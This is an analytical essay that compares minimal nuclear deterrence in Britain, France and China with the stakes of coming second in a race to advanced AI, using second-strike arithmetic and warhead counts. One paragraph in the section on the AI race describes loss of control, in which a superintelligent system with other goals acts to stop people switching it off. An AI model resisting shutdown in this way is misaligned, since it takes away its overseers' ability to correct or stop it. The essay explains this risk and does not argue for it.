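# Minimal Nuclear Deterrence and the Cost of Coming Second in an AI Race

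## What is minimal deterrence, and what does it mean to come second in an AI race?

Minimal deterrence (also minimum or finite deterrence) is the policy of holding only enough nuclear weapons to threaten an attacker with unacceptable damage. Britain, France and China have each followed some version of it. Their arsenals were always far smaller than the American and Soviet arsenals at their peak, yet all three governments considered their countries secure. France has 290 warheads, according to the German broadcaster DW, and the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) puts the world total at 12,187.

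People now make a similar comparison about artificial intelligence. Many who follow the competition between the United States and China expect it to be winner-take-all, with the first gaining nearly everything and the second nearly nothing. If they are right, the record of the small nuclear powers gives whoever falls behind little reason for reassurance. Judging this requires understanding how a small arsenal protects its owner and being careful with the word "second", which covers very different situations.

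### Deterrence by retaliation

Deterrence means discouraging an act by threatening harm that would outweigh its benefits. With nuclear weapons, that harm is retaliation. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) answered that this is true only if the aggressor need not fear retaliation. If he must fear it, even a guaranteed victory would not be worth having, because he would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation ever had. A good chance of retaliation is enough to deter him, or even the belief that there is a good chance. Under those conditions, Brodie thought, it would make "relatively little difference if one power had more bombs" than the other.

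All of this assumes that the victim can still retaliate. Brodie wanted the retaliatory force dispersed and underground for that reason, but *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) showed how hard this condition is to meet. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be madness even for an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND Corporation analyst, replied that the ten bombs would probably never arrive. Even if the bombers were kept at ten separate sites in the strongest shelters imaginable, he estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

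Deterrence therefore depends on the ability to strike second. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack, and Wohlstetter listed what a force must do to deliver one. It has to run safely for years at a bearable cost, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Failing any one of these requirements is enough to undermine the threat. He was writing mostly about bombers on known airfields. He thought Polaris, a missile fired from submarines, looked extremely promising, but he doubted that any single weapon would solve the whole problem.

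Counterforce means attacking the enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, so that it cannot retaliate. Parity means having forces about equal to a rival's. The superpowers had reached it by 1985, when Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985), in *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals*, counted 20,792 American warheads and 19,701 Soviet ones. But each side's safety depended on having weapons that would survive a first strike, rather than on parity. A small force hidden at sea would invite attack less than a much larger one parked on open runways, even if the larger one matched the rival's. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that a first strike in a crisis could destroy no more than about half of the other side's strategic weapons, but would have to destroy about 99 per cent of them even to begin to free the attacker from the threat of retaliation.

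### How many are enough?

If survival matters more than size, there should be a point beyond which more survivable weapons add little security. This is the idea of nuclear sufficiency, and minimal deterrence is the policy of stopping near that point. Feiveson and colleagues trace it to the US Navy, which argued in the late 1950s that 232 Polaris missiles safe from attack would suffice "to destroy all of Russia". (The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was meanwhile adding 645 Soviet airfields to its target list.)

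Pentagon analysts later quantified the diminishing returns. The U.S. State Department's *102. Editorial Note* records that they defined "assured destruction" as a retaliatory strike that would kill 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. They estimated that 100 one-megaton warheads would kill 15 per cent of the population and destroy 59 per cent of industrial capacity. Doubling the number to 200 raised the figures only to 21 and 72 per cent, enough to meet both criteria. Feiveson and colleagues point out that such calculations seem to have left out fallout and economic collapse, so returns probably diminish even sooner. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser whom they quote, thought the calculations unreal and wrote that any actual political leader would consider even one hydrogen bomb on one city a catastrophic blunder.

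These figures count warheads that arrive. If a country owns *N* warheads, a share *s* of them survives a first strike, and a share *g* of the survivors gets through the enemy's defences, then *N* × *s* × *g* warheads arrive. To land 100 when half survive and four in five of those get through, the country must own 250. A rival's stockpile matters only so far as it lowers *s*, and Feiveson and colleagues found that the effect was often small. In their calculations, the surviving share depended mainly on how many submarines were at sea and how many bombers were on alert, and hardly on how many warheads the attacker fired.

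That is the strongest reason to think that nuclear security has a threshold, but it doesn't establish where the threshold lies. Brookings' *How much was enough* collects official American figures, from General Maxwell Taylor's "few hundred" missiles in 1960 to the 200–250 missiles and bombers on each side, carrying up to 2,000 warheads, that President Carter asked the Pentagon to consider in 1977. Feiveson and colleagues themselves proposed 2,000 warheads each, seven times what France has now, because they feared that much deeper cuts would make it matter again who struck first. Some people rejected the idea outright. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a comment on Wohlstetter's article, concluded from it that a deterrent must be "overwhelming — not marginal", since only the weapons that survive a first strike count.

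The superpowers also chose to go beyond sufficiency. They wanted weapons to use against military targets, and the United States wanted to deter attacks on its allies as well as on itself. Even states that profess restraint revise their numbers. French doctrine has long called for "strict sufficiency", a limited force able to do unacceptable damage to any adversary. China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026) reports that President Macron announced in March 2026 that France would add warheads. The threshold therefore changes, partly with what rivals can do to *s* and *g* and partly with what a government wants its weapons to deter.

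### The terms of the AI race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as capable people. Definitions vary. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) set the threshold at the level of the most competent humans, and note that a few people think AGI has already arrived. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far above us as we are above frogs.

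The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that do AI research would help build better systems, which would do the research better still, and so on. This feedback is called an intelligence explosion, and it is why a six-month lead in AI worries people who wouldn't worry about a six-month lead in aircraft design. People disagree about whether it will happen. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas take time to procure and manufacture.

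A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Dominating a nuclear power would be very hard, because the leader would have to push *s* or *g* close to zero, for instance by finding every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that superintelligence could do this, but also the view of the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures would defeat it. The second-place payoff is what a state can expect to keep or gain if its rival reaches advanced AI first. If a hostile rival gained a decisive advantage, that payoff would be close to nothing.

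Loss of control is a different kind of danger, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, whoever built it. Training rewards an AI for behaving as its makers want but doesn't show them why it behaves that way, and a superintelligent system with other goals would have good reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. The country that finished first would then suffer along with everyone else. Nuclear weapons have always carried a risk of accidents and unauthorised launches, but they have no close counterpart to this danger because warheads don't develop goals of their own.

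### Fewer, later or none

A country can be second because it has fewer weapons than its rival, gets them later, or has none. Brodie discussed all three cases in a single essay. He worried little about having fewer bombs. The first danger he listed was an enemy monopoly, because a monopolist has no retaliation to fear. He also warned that if a war began before either side had the bomb, whoever built it first in quantity would be "under enormous temptation to use it" before the other caught up.

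A country that sees itself falling behind may also be tempted to launch a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack thought to be imminent. This temptation makes arriving later dangerous, and the degree of danger depends on how long the gap lasts and what each side can do to the other before it closes.

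Britain, France and China each went through three stages. After the United States tested its first bomb in 1945, they spent years without one, until Britain tested its own in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Each then had only a handful of bombs, and only later had what people now remember, a small force next to a large one. The reassuring part of this history is the last stage, when each country had fewer weapons than a larger power.

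Japan in August 1945 and France today both count as behind the United States in nuclear weapons. But Japan, as Brodie noted, had no means of answering in kind and was already beaten by the time the bombs fell, whereas France can retaliate from submarines. France's present safety doesn't show that getting the bomb late does little harm, because France had no bomb for fifteen years after the United States got it, and a French second strike could not have protected it during that time.

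The same mistake turns up in arguments about AI, where it tends to make the new technology look worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI and calculate how much a player must stand to gain before moving first beats waiting. In the standoff, the required gain rises in proportion to the damage a nuclear war would do, and a credible second strike raises it further. In the AGI race, the expected damage drops out of the calculation because waiting doesn't make the catastrophe less likely, and the player who waits gets a payoff near zero. Much of this difference comes from what each case assumes about second place, rather than from the technologies. Both nuclear players are armed, whereas the AGI player who waits has nothing when the leader reaches AGI and no chance to catch up. If only one nuclear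 player were armed, as in 1945, there would be no second strike in that case either.

Most fears about AI are about developing it later than a rival. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the Soviet Union was behind, is therefore a fairer comparison than France's smaller arsenal beside Russia's. The fears may still be right, because a delay of a few months might do more harm in AI than four years did with the bomb, but that needs a separate argument.

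### What the nuclear comparison can carry

Researchers on AI governance have argued for years over how far to trust comparisons with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. They broadly agree that both technologies have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. They also find the terms of deterrence theory useful, even where those terms mainly help explain how AI differs. Several also discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they treat that as a warning about any AI agreement that freezes one country's lead.

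They are much more doubtful about copying nuclear institutions. Inspectors can count missiles and weigh uranium, but software is easy to hide and changes quickly. Private companies, which had no comparable role in the early nuclear programmes, do most of the work on AI. And no AI disaster has yet produced the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology only in its consequences, not in its physics, and that the key difference is how fast AI spreads, since copies of a released model cost almost nothing.

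The comparison is popular partly because it is convenient. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that no historical analogy fits perfectly, but gives three reasons for using the nuclear one: the size of the stakes, the long record of arms control between enemies, and the intuitions AI researchers already have about deterrence. The third is a good reason to choose the example, but it isn't evidence that AI works the same way.

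The most important objection here is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and not a weapon. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree, for this reason, that the competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though they accept that an arms race in military uses of AI could take place within it. A nuclear warhead has one use, and a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from more warheads. But more or better AI could bring faster science, a larger economy, stronger conventional forces and quicker progress in AI itself, and none of these has an obvious point at which a country has enough.

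However, general-purpose technologies usually spread, and many countries that adopted electricity late are rich and independent today. A country with half as much AI as its rival might be poorer and weaker without being at its rival's mercy. It might also need AI only for certain things, such as defences good enough to keep its networks running and its submarines hidden. In that case there could be a sufficient level of AI, which would depend on what the rival's AI can do. But if each gain in AI makes the next one come faster, a level that protects a country one year may not protect it the next. The question to test is therefore whether security in AI depends on passing a threshold, as it largely did with nuclear weapons, or on staying level with the leader.

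## Why could Britain, France and China rely on small nuclear arsenals?

A larger arsenal protects an attacker only to the extent that it can destroy the victim's weapons before they are launched. Britain, France and China could therefore hope to be secure with far smaller arsenals than an attacker's, as long as the attacker expected to lose more from retaliation than it could gain from attacking.

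The comparison fits in one line. On average, an attack pays only if

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is what the attacker would gain, *L* is what retaliation would cost it, and *p* is the chance that retaliation gets through. Suppose that conquering a country is worth two cities to the attacker, and that the attempt carries a 50 per cent chance of losing ten. The attack then costs five cities on average and gains two. A cautious leader might refuse at much better odds than these, because an average is little comfort to someone who can fight the war only once.

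A small nuclear power can't do much about *G*. It can raise *L* by building more warheads, and it can raise *p* by making sure some of them survive. More warheads help with both, but only until the arsenal reaches a fairly small size.

### The chance that nothing arrives

An attacker considering a first strike will want to know its chance of escaping retaliation altogether, as well as how many warheads would arrive on average. Suppose each warhead has a 5 per cent chance of surviving and reaching its target, independently of the others. Each then fails with probability 0.95, and all *N* fail with probability 0.95 to the power *N*.

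If the defending country has 20 warheads, there is a 36 per cent chance that none reaches the attacker, and a reckless government might attack at those odds. With 100 warheads, the chance falls to 0.6 per cent. Expanding the arsenal to 1,000 removes only the remaining 0.6 per cent.

Now suppose all *N* warheads are on one submarine, and the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding and sinking it before it fires. If the submarine escapes, each warhead has the same 5 per cent chance of arriving as before. The chance that none arrives is now 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95^*N*. Adding warheads shrinks only the second term, so the chance that none arrives always stays above 10 per cent.

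| Warheads | Chance that none arrives if each survives or fails separately | Chance that none arrives if all are on one submarine |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10.5% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 10% |

By this measure, a thousand warheads on one submarine deter no better than 45 warheads that survive or fail separately. Adding a second submarine would help far more than adding another thousand warheads to the first. If the enemy has to find each submarine independently, the second one cuts the chance of no retaliation from about 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. If a single new sensor would reveal both, the chance stays near 10 per cent, which is a reason to keep some weapons on aircraft or mobile launchers as well.

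An attacker might be willing to lose one city but not five. At the same 5 per cent odds, a country would need about 180 warheads to be 95 per cent sure of landing at least five. If better hiding places and better missiles raised each warhead's chance to 50 per cent, 16 would be enough. Posture, meaning where a force is based, how ready it is and what orders it has, therefore matters more than the number of warheads. But a government can't work out from this arithmetic how many cities it has to threaten, and Britain, France and China each reached a different answer.

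### Britain and the Moscow criterion

British officials tried to calculate how much damage would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. *Unacceptable Damage* (Ainslie, 2013) follows their attempts through declassified files. Ainslie campaigned against nuclear weapons, but he quotes the documents at length. In the late 1950s a Ministry of Defence team known as JIGSAW estimated how many warheads would make Soviet society break down. One of its estimates was 100 to 200, and another was 17,670. A separate committee picked 40 cities as the target. Its chairman thought the number arbitrary and proposed ten, the air force thought ten too few, and the Treasury liked a low number because it would be cheaper. Ministers settled on 15 cities.

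In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged that losing 20 major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union. But it thought the certain loss of the five largest, including Moscow, might be enough to deter Soviet leaders, because it would leave them "at an unacceptable disadvantage in relation to the United States". Officials came to call this lower standard the Moscow criterion.

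Britain could rely on a small nuclear force partly because it only had to be able to damage the Soviet Union enough for the United States to win the larger contest, not destroy it. Even a successful attack on Britain would then leave the Soviet Union worse off. A third power benefits in this way from the rivalry between the two leading powers. By the same logic, it would have to threaten more damage if the attacker had no other great rival.

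The standards also suited Polaris, the American submarine missile that Britain arranged to acquire at the end of 1962. One submarine on patrol could meet the five-city standard, and two could meet the 20-city one. Ainslie reports that in 1965 the ministry expected 13 of a submarine's 16 missiles to reach their targets, destroying Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. In a study two years later, two submarines had a 96 per cent chance of hitting 20 cities if the Soviet Union had no effective missile defences.

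The Royal Navy used the 20-city standard to argue for a fifth submarine, which would have allowed it to keep two at sea, but it lost the argument. By 1969 officials had accepted that the seven to ten cities within reach of one submarine were enough, though they admitted that the margin was narrow. Britain still promises to keep at least one submarine on patrol at all times (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*), so an attacker can't wait for a day when every boat is in port. But when only one is at sea, British retaliation depends on that boat staying hidden, however many warheads Britain owns.

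Soviet missile defences around Moscow then changed what the criterion meant. A 1972 ministry study argued that the defences marked the places Soviet leaders valued most, so a force that could get through them could do unacceptable damage almost by definition. Destroying undefended cities might also be enough, but this would be hard to prove. According to RUSI's *Britain’s Deterrent and the ‘Moscow Criterion’*, the ability to strike Moscow with relative certainty became the main benchmark in British policy circles, although no government has defined precisely what its "minimum and credible" deterrent must do. But from 1976 to 1982 a lone submarine could not guarantee the required damage to Moscow, so the ministry planned for it to attack five or ten undefended cities instead.

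Some in the government thought the standard too high. In 1977 the foreign secretary, David Owen, challenged the need to destroy Moscow, and he later proposed a standard of one million dead. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, thought that figure about ten times too low. Both men were guessing at how Soviet leaders thought, and nothing in the files could settle the question.

Quinlan later said that British officials looked at what the existing or planned force could do and asked whether that would suffice, although the logical approach was to work out what deterrence required and then build it. The figures of five and 20 cities are therefore better evidence of how officials in a small nuclear power reason than of how much damage would have deterred the Soviet Union. Officials argued about cities, submarines and missile defences, but paid little attention to the number of Soviet warheads.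 By contrast, SIPRI puts the number of targets in NATO's Cold War planning at more than 18,500.

### France and the value of the prize

French strategists began from *G*, the attacker's gain. Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general, was the best-known theorist of the nuclear force that President Charles de Gaulle built up in the 1960s. *De Gaulle’s Force de Dissuasion*, a 1964 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how he thought the world changed in 1957, when the Soviet Union developed a missile that could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. The missile exposed American territory to direct attack, and Gallois believed that the resulting balance of terror guaranteed "if not universal peace, at least the integrity of the Great Powers".

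Gallois observed that countries had once gone to war over trifles. France, for example, had used a fly-swatter blow to its consul's face as a reason to invade Algiers. He thought that a war between two countries with nuclear weapons would do damage out of all proportion to anything the winner could gain. De Gaulle also wanted a French nuclear force because France could not be certain that an American president would risk American cities to defend Paris.

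French doctrine required France to threaten more damage than conquering it was worth to an attacker, even if that was less than a superpower could threaten. Strategists call this proportional deterrence, or deterrence of the strong by the weak. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Soviet Union would accept losing three cities to conquer France and 30 to eliminate the United States. If retaliation has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, France has to threaten at least four cities and the United States at least 34. On this reasoning, a smaller country needs fewer weapons because an attacker gains less by conquering it.

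The British came close to the same idea. In 1971 Hermann Bondi, the chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, wrote that if the force only had to protect Britain, being able to destroy Riga or Odessa might be quite sufficient. He thought that protecting West Germany as well would require a good chance of destroying Moscow, or a near certainty of destroying several other large cities. According to Ainslie, one colleague objected that losing a couple of western cities would make no real difference to the Soviet Union's standing against the United States. Bondi raised his requirements after another asked whether he would want to explain to the French a force with an even chance of destroying Riga.

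The disagreement shows that proportional deterrence is vulnerable because it depends on how much the attacker values the prize. Soviet leaders might not have accepted the loss of four cities to conquer France alone, but they might have accepted the loss of many more if the conquest would have completed their control of western Europe or ended a war they feared losing. The prize can also become more valuable during a crisis, while the deterrent stays the same size. A country that relies on this doctrine would be wise to threaten much more damage than it calculates is necessary.

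The doctrine also covers less than American policy did. A force scaled to the value of France is less likely to deter an attack on a neighbouring country than one on France itself. Even for France, it works only if the enemy believes that a French president would order retaliation knowing what would follow. However, because cities are large and can't move, France did not need the accuracy or the number of weapons required to destroy missile silos, and it could spend its money on submarines that would survive an attack.

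### China and assured retaliation

After its first nuclear test in 1964, China announced that it opposed arms races and would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, Fravel and Medeiros studied speeches, memoirs and military texts from the decades that followed. They found that Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping saw two main uses for the bomb, deterring nuclear attack and resisting nuclear blackmail, and had no interest in fighting a nuclear war. In 1956 Mao said that China could not do without the bomb if it didn't want to be bullied.

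Fravel and Medeiros call China's policy assured retaliation. A small number of weapons that can survive an attack is enough to deter an enemy, because the enemy knows it will suffer unacceptable damage in return. Deng told the Canadian prime minister in 1983, "If they want to destroy us, they themselves will also suffer some retaliation," but didn't say how much. Mao reportedly told the French writer André Malraux that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. No document shows that either leader worked out how much damage would be unacceptable, or how many weapons would have to survive to inflict it.

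In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, soon to be defence minister, said that China's task was to make sure it could strike back, which did not depend on matching the enemy's numbers. He wanted weapons that could survive a surprise attack and be prepared for launch quickly, and he thought accuracy could wait until both problems were solved. His priorities resemble Wohlstetter's requirements for a second strike, and they are consistent with the arithmetic in putting posture ahead of numbers.

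China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first makes a small force easier to justify. A country that will use them only in retaliation does not need small ones for the battlefield, or weapons accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles before launch. It can also keep its warheads in storage, where accidents and unauthorised launches are less likely. But it depends more on its forces surviving, because it must be able to absorb the enemy's full attack and still retaliate. Neither Britain nor France has made the same promise, partly because both also wanted nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion with conventional forces.

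For decades, China's force was slow to launch and easy to destroy once found, but China could make up for some of this weakness by keeping an enemy unsure whether it had found every missile. A 1987 military textbook quoted by Fravel and Medeiros called for more missile bases and for moving missiles around so that an enemy could not determine the launch sites. Planners also relied on decoys and on secrecy about the size of the force. An attacker that is 90 per cent sure it has found every missile faces a 10 per cent chance that it has missed at least one, the same doubt as in the submarine example, and firing more warheads at the known sites doesn't remove it.

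Analysts disagree about whether China's restraint was deliberate. In his dissertation, *The Minimum Means of Reprisal* (2004), the American analyst Jeffrey Lewis counted about 80 deployed Chinese warheads, all for land-based missiles and kept in storage. China had kept to this pattern even as its view of foreign threats changed greatly, which suggested to Lewis that the pattern was a choice. His book of the same title attributes it to a belief that changes in the size and readiness of nuclear forces make little difference to deterrence.

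Fravel and Medeiros object that Lewis infers Chinese leaders' beliefs from the force they built, when a poor or disorganised country might have built the same force without holding those beliefs. They do find the beliefs in the leaders' own words, but they also attribute the force partly to China's political turmoil. The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, paralysed military research, and nobody in the armed forces could question Mao's views. The rocket forces produced what was probably their first systematic study of nuclear operations only in the mid-1980s, more than 20 years after China's first nuclear test.

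Lewis is more convincing on the number of warheads. Fravel and Medeiros themselves note that China had enough nuclear material for a larger and more capable arsenal, but it chose not to build one. Turmoil better explains why China went so long without detailed plans for using its weapons. China's leaders never treated a sufficient arsenal as a fixed number of warheads. Deng said in 1978 that China would stop developing nuclear weapons once it could counterattack, but three years later he said it would have more if others did.

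### The stockpiles then and now

The table below compares the five arsenals in the mid-1980s, near the height of the Cold War, with the latest estimates. The 2026 figures count warheads available to the armed forces and leave out retired ones awaiting dismantlement. They come from the Federation of American Scientists' running count, *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). The older American and Soviet figures are 1985 estimates by Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, and those for Britain, France and China come from Fravel and Medeiros, who say that China may have had as many as 151 warheads in 1985, roughly half of what Britain and France had.

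| Country | Mid-1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 20,792 | 3,700 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 19,701 (probably far too low) | 4,400 |
| Britain | about 300 | 225 |
| France | about 300 | 290 |
| China | up to 151 | 620 |

The 1985 estimate of the Soviet arsenal is too low, perhaps by 20,000 warheads or more. Kristensen and colleagues now put the world total at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, and most of what remains after subtracting the other countries in the table must have been Soviet. The 1985 estimate either missed a large part of the arsenal or left out whole classes of weapons. This error would matter a great deal if security depended on the ratio between arsenals, but it would have changed very little for a British planner who wanted to know whether one submarine could destroy five cities.

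Changes in stockpiles since 1985 support the same conclusion. The American stockpile has fallen by more than four-fifths and the British one by about a quarter. The United States had roughly 70 times as many warheads as Britain in 1985 and has about 16 times as many now. If Britain and France had been aiming at some fraction of a superpower's arsenal, they could have made far deeper cuts. They kept forces of a few hundred warheads, much as one would expect if they were aiming at a fixed amount of damage. Habit and the cost of redesigning a force could also explain this, so it supports the conclusion but doesn't prove it.

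China's stockpile, by contrast, has grown to about four times its 1985 size. But *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) finds no evidence that the build-up will lead to parity with the United States. Even the Pentagon's highest projection, 1,500 warheads by 2035, is less than half of the current American stockpile.

The three countries also differ greatly in how much of their stockpiles they deploy. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that France has deployed 280 of its 290 warheads and Britain 120 of its 225, while China has deployed only 34 of its 620 and stores nearly all the rest separately from their launchers. They estimate that a British submarine carries about 40 warheads. With one submarine on patrol, the British warheads most likely to survive a surprise attack make up less than a fifth of the country's stockpile and equal about 1 per cent of Russia's.

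## How secure were the smaller nuclear powers in fact?

Since Britain, France and China built nuclear weapons, no enemy has invaded their homelands or used nuclear weapons against them. Their small arsenals may be the reason. But a country can also escape attack because a stronger ally protects it, or because nobody has much to gain by attacking it, so the absence of attacks doesn't show which explanation is right.

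### The American alliance

Britain and France belonged to NATO throughout the Cold War, so Soviet leaders considering an attack on either also had to consider American retaliation. Suppose they put the chance of American retaliation for an attack on Britain at 70 per cent and of British retaliation at 50 per cent. If the two were independent, the chance of escaping both was 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. Without the British force it would have been 30 per cent, and without the American one 50 per cent. The Soviet Union might have held back in all three cases or only when it faced both forces, and we can't tell which from forty years without an attack.

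De Gaulle wanted French nuclear weapons because he doubted that the United States would keep its promise to defend France. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command but kept it in the alliance. His doubt explains what a French force added, but it doesn't show that the force would have been enough alone, because Soviet leaders could never rule out that the Americans would fight for France.

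China is a better test because it had broken with the Soviet Union before it first detonated a nuclear weapon in 1964, and it had no nuclear ally. But Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, an article based largely on Chinese-language sources, calls the United States of the 1980s a "quasi-ally" of China. One of the three faced both superpowers without another power's support only from 1964 until China's opening to Washington in the early 1970s, and China's force was at its weakest in those years.

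### What Britain and France have changed

If both countries owed much of their security to American protection, doubts about it should lead them to rely more on their own forces. Of the two, France has gone further. On 2 March 2026, President Macron announced the first increase in France's warhead count since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*, and France will no longer publish the size of its arsenal. Macron also introduced "forward deterrence", under which allies take part in French nuclear exercises and host French strategic aircraft for short periods. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists seven such allies, including Germany, Poland, Greece and Sweden.

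However, Marcuz (2026) writes in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* that Paris wants to complement American protection of Europe, not replace it. The French defence ministry's *La dissuasion nucléaire française* gives two other reasons for the increase: threats have become more complex, and France expects enemy defences to improve. The ministry rejects parity with other nuclear powers and says the size of the arsenal naturally changes but is always sufficient. France followed the same principle of sufficiency in 2008, when it cut its arsenal to below 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum.

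Britain has moved closer to both the United States and France. In 2025 it announced that it would buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, which will give the Royal Air Force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. Kristensen and Korda also describe Britain's continuing dependence on the American Trident missile programme, and the concern in 2025 that President Trump's unpredictability had made the partnership less reliable. Britain signed a new nuclear coordination agreement with France the same year, according to SIPRI. In 2021 Britain had already raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260 and stopped disclosing how many it held, a policy that the 2025 defence review reaffirmed. Doubts about Trump's second term can't explain the 2021 decision, because Britain made it four years before that term began.

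France makes its own warheads, missiles and submarines, and its president alone decides whether to use them. Its force would therefore survive the end of the American alliance intact. Britain would keep its warheads and submarines but would have to find another way to maintain its missiles.

### China's vulnerable decades

For years after its first nuclear test, China could not count on being able to retaliate against any attacker. In 1965 its leaders approved a plan to develop four types of missile in eight years. They intended the first to target the Soviet Far East and American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the last to target the continental United States. Zhang reports that after fighting broke out on the Soviet border in 1969, China rushed the warhead for one of these missiles into production before its proof test.

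By the 1980s China could hit Soviet cities. Its leaders judged this sufficient, and they stopped building up the force and producing material for new warheads. This is good evidence that a state can stop building once it judges its arsenal sufficient. But China still had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States. Fravel and Medeiros wrote in 2010 that China had only recently introduced its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles and had yet to field its missile submarine force. Even in 2019, according to Zhang, most Chinese warheads were on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States.

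The usual reply is that doubt was enough to deter an attack, since no attacker could be sure of finding every Chinese missile. The closest test came in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted that they might strike China's nuclear sites but never did. Fear that a Chinese bomb would survive may have stopped them, but the prospect of a land war with the world's most populous country, or American disapproval, may also have done so.

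The United States had little to gain from attacking China once the two countries were cooperating against Moscow. In the earlier inequality, *G* was low, so even a small chance of losing one city, or a base in Japan, could outweigh it. China's survival therefore shows that a poor deterrent can be enough against an enemy with little to gain, but we can infer far less from it about how the same force would have fared in a war over Taiwan.

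### Did superiority still matter?

The ability to strike back might deter a nuclear attack and still leave a state at a disadvantage in a crisis. In 2013 the political scientist Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He thought this was because a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can let the danger of war rise further before it gives in.

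In a simplified version of the argument, a government that values what is at stake at *V* and would lose *L* in a nuclear war should accept a risk of war no greater than *V*/*L*. Suppose both sides think the stake is worth one city, and that a war would destroy ten of the stronger side's cities and a hundred of the weaker side's. The stronger side can then tolerate a 10 per cent risk of war and the weaker side only 1 per cent, so the weaker side should back down first.

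Robert Jervis argued for decades that nuclear superiority was nearly useless once both sides had a second-strike capability, and he emphasised the importance of *V*. If the weaker side is defending its own territory and values it at 20 cities, it can tolerate a 20 per cent risk and will outlast its opponent. Governments also can't estimate *L* well enough to make fine distinctions, and Jervis doubted that leaders facing the destruction of their country would care much whether the enemy would suffer somewhat more.

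The evidence from past crises is thin. Kroenig's 52 pairings count each confrontation from both sides, so there are far fewer than 52 independent cases. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at more than 200 threats meant to make an opponent give something up, and found that nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Even in the best-known case, it is hard to say which side won. In 1962 the Soviet Union, which had far fewer weapons able to reach its enemy, withdrew its missiles from Cuba, but the United States secretly agreed to withdraw its own from Turkey. Six of President Kennedy's advisers who took part in the deliberations wrote twenty years later that American nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor, though they had motives of their own for saying so.

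Keir Lieber and Daryl Press question whether a second strike stays secure at all. In 2006 they calculated that an American surprise attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. They later estimated that an American land-based missile warhead had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that a submarine-launched one had about an 80 per cent chance in 2017. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo and they succeed or fail independently, the share of silos that survives falls from 21 per cent to 4 per cent. A country that wanted ten silos to survive would have needed 47 against the 1985 warheads and 250 against the 2017 ones.

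Submarines and mobile missiles are harder to destroy, though Lieber and Press argue that better sensors are eroding that advantage too. Critics answer that an attacker would have to succeed almost perfectly on the first attempt, against an enemy that has been adapting for years.

Brendan Green's history of the late Cold War supports both sides. American officials pursued accurate missiles and better ways of tracking Soviet submarines because they did not accept that the nuclear balance had stopped mattering. Soviet leaders, who had tens of thousands of warheads, worried that their retaliation might fail and spent heavily on mobile missiles and more resilient command systems. For Jervis, such behaviour showed that governments had failed to understand their situation. Even if he was right, deterrence works through what leaders believe, and a leader who wrongly thinks his weapons are vulnerable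 may still give way or launch early. The Soviet Union did, however, keep its ability to retaliate. Britain and France never had to hide their submarines from the American navy, which was much better at finding submarines than the Soviet navy was.

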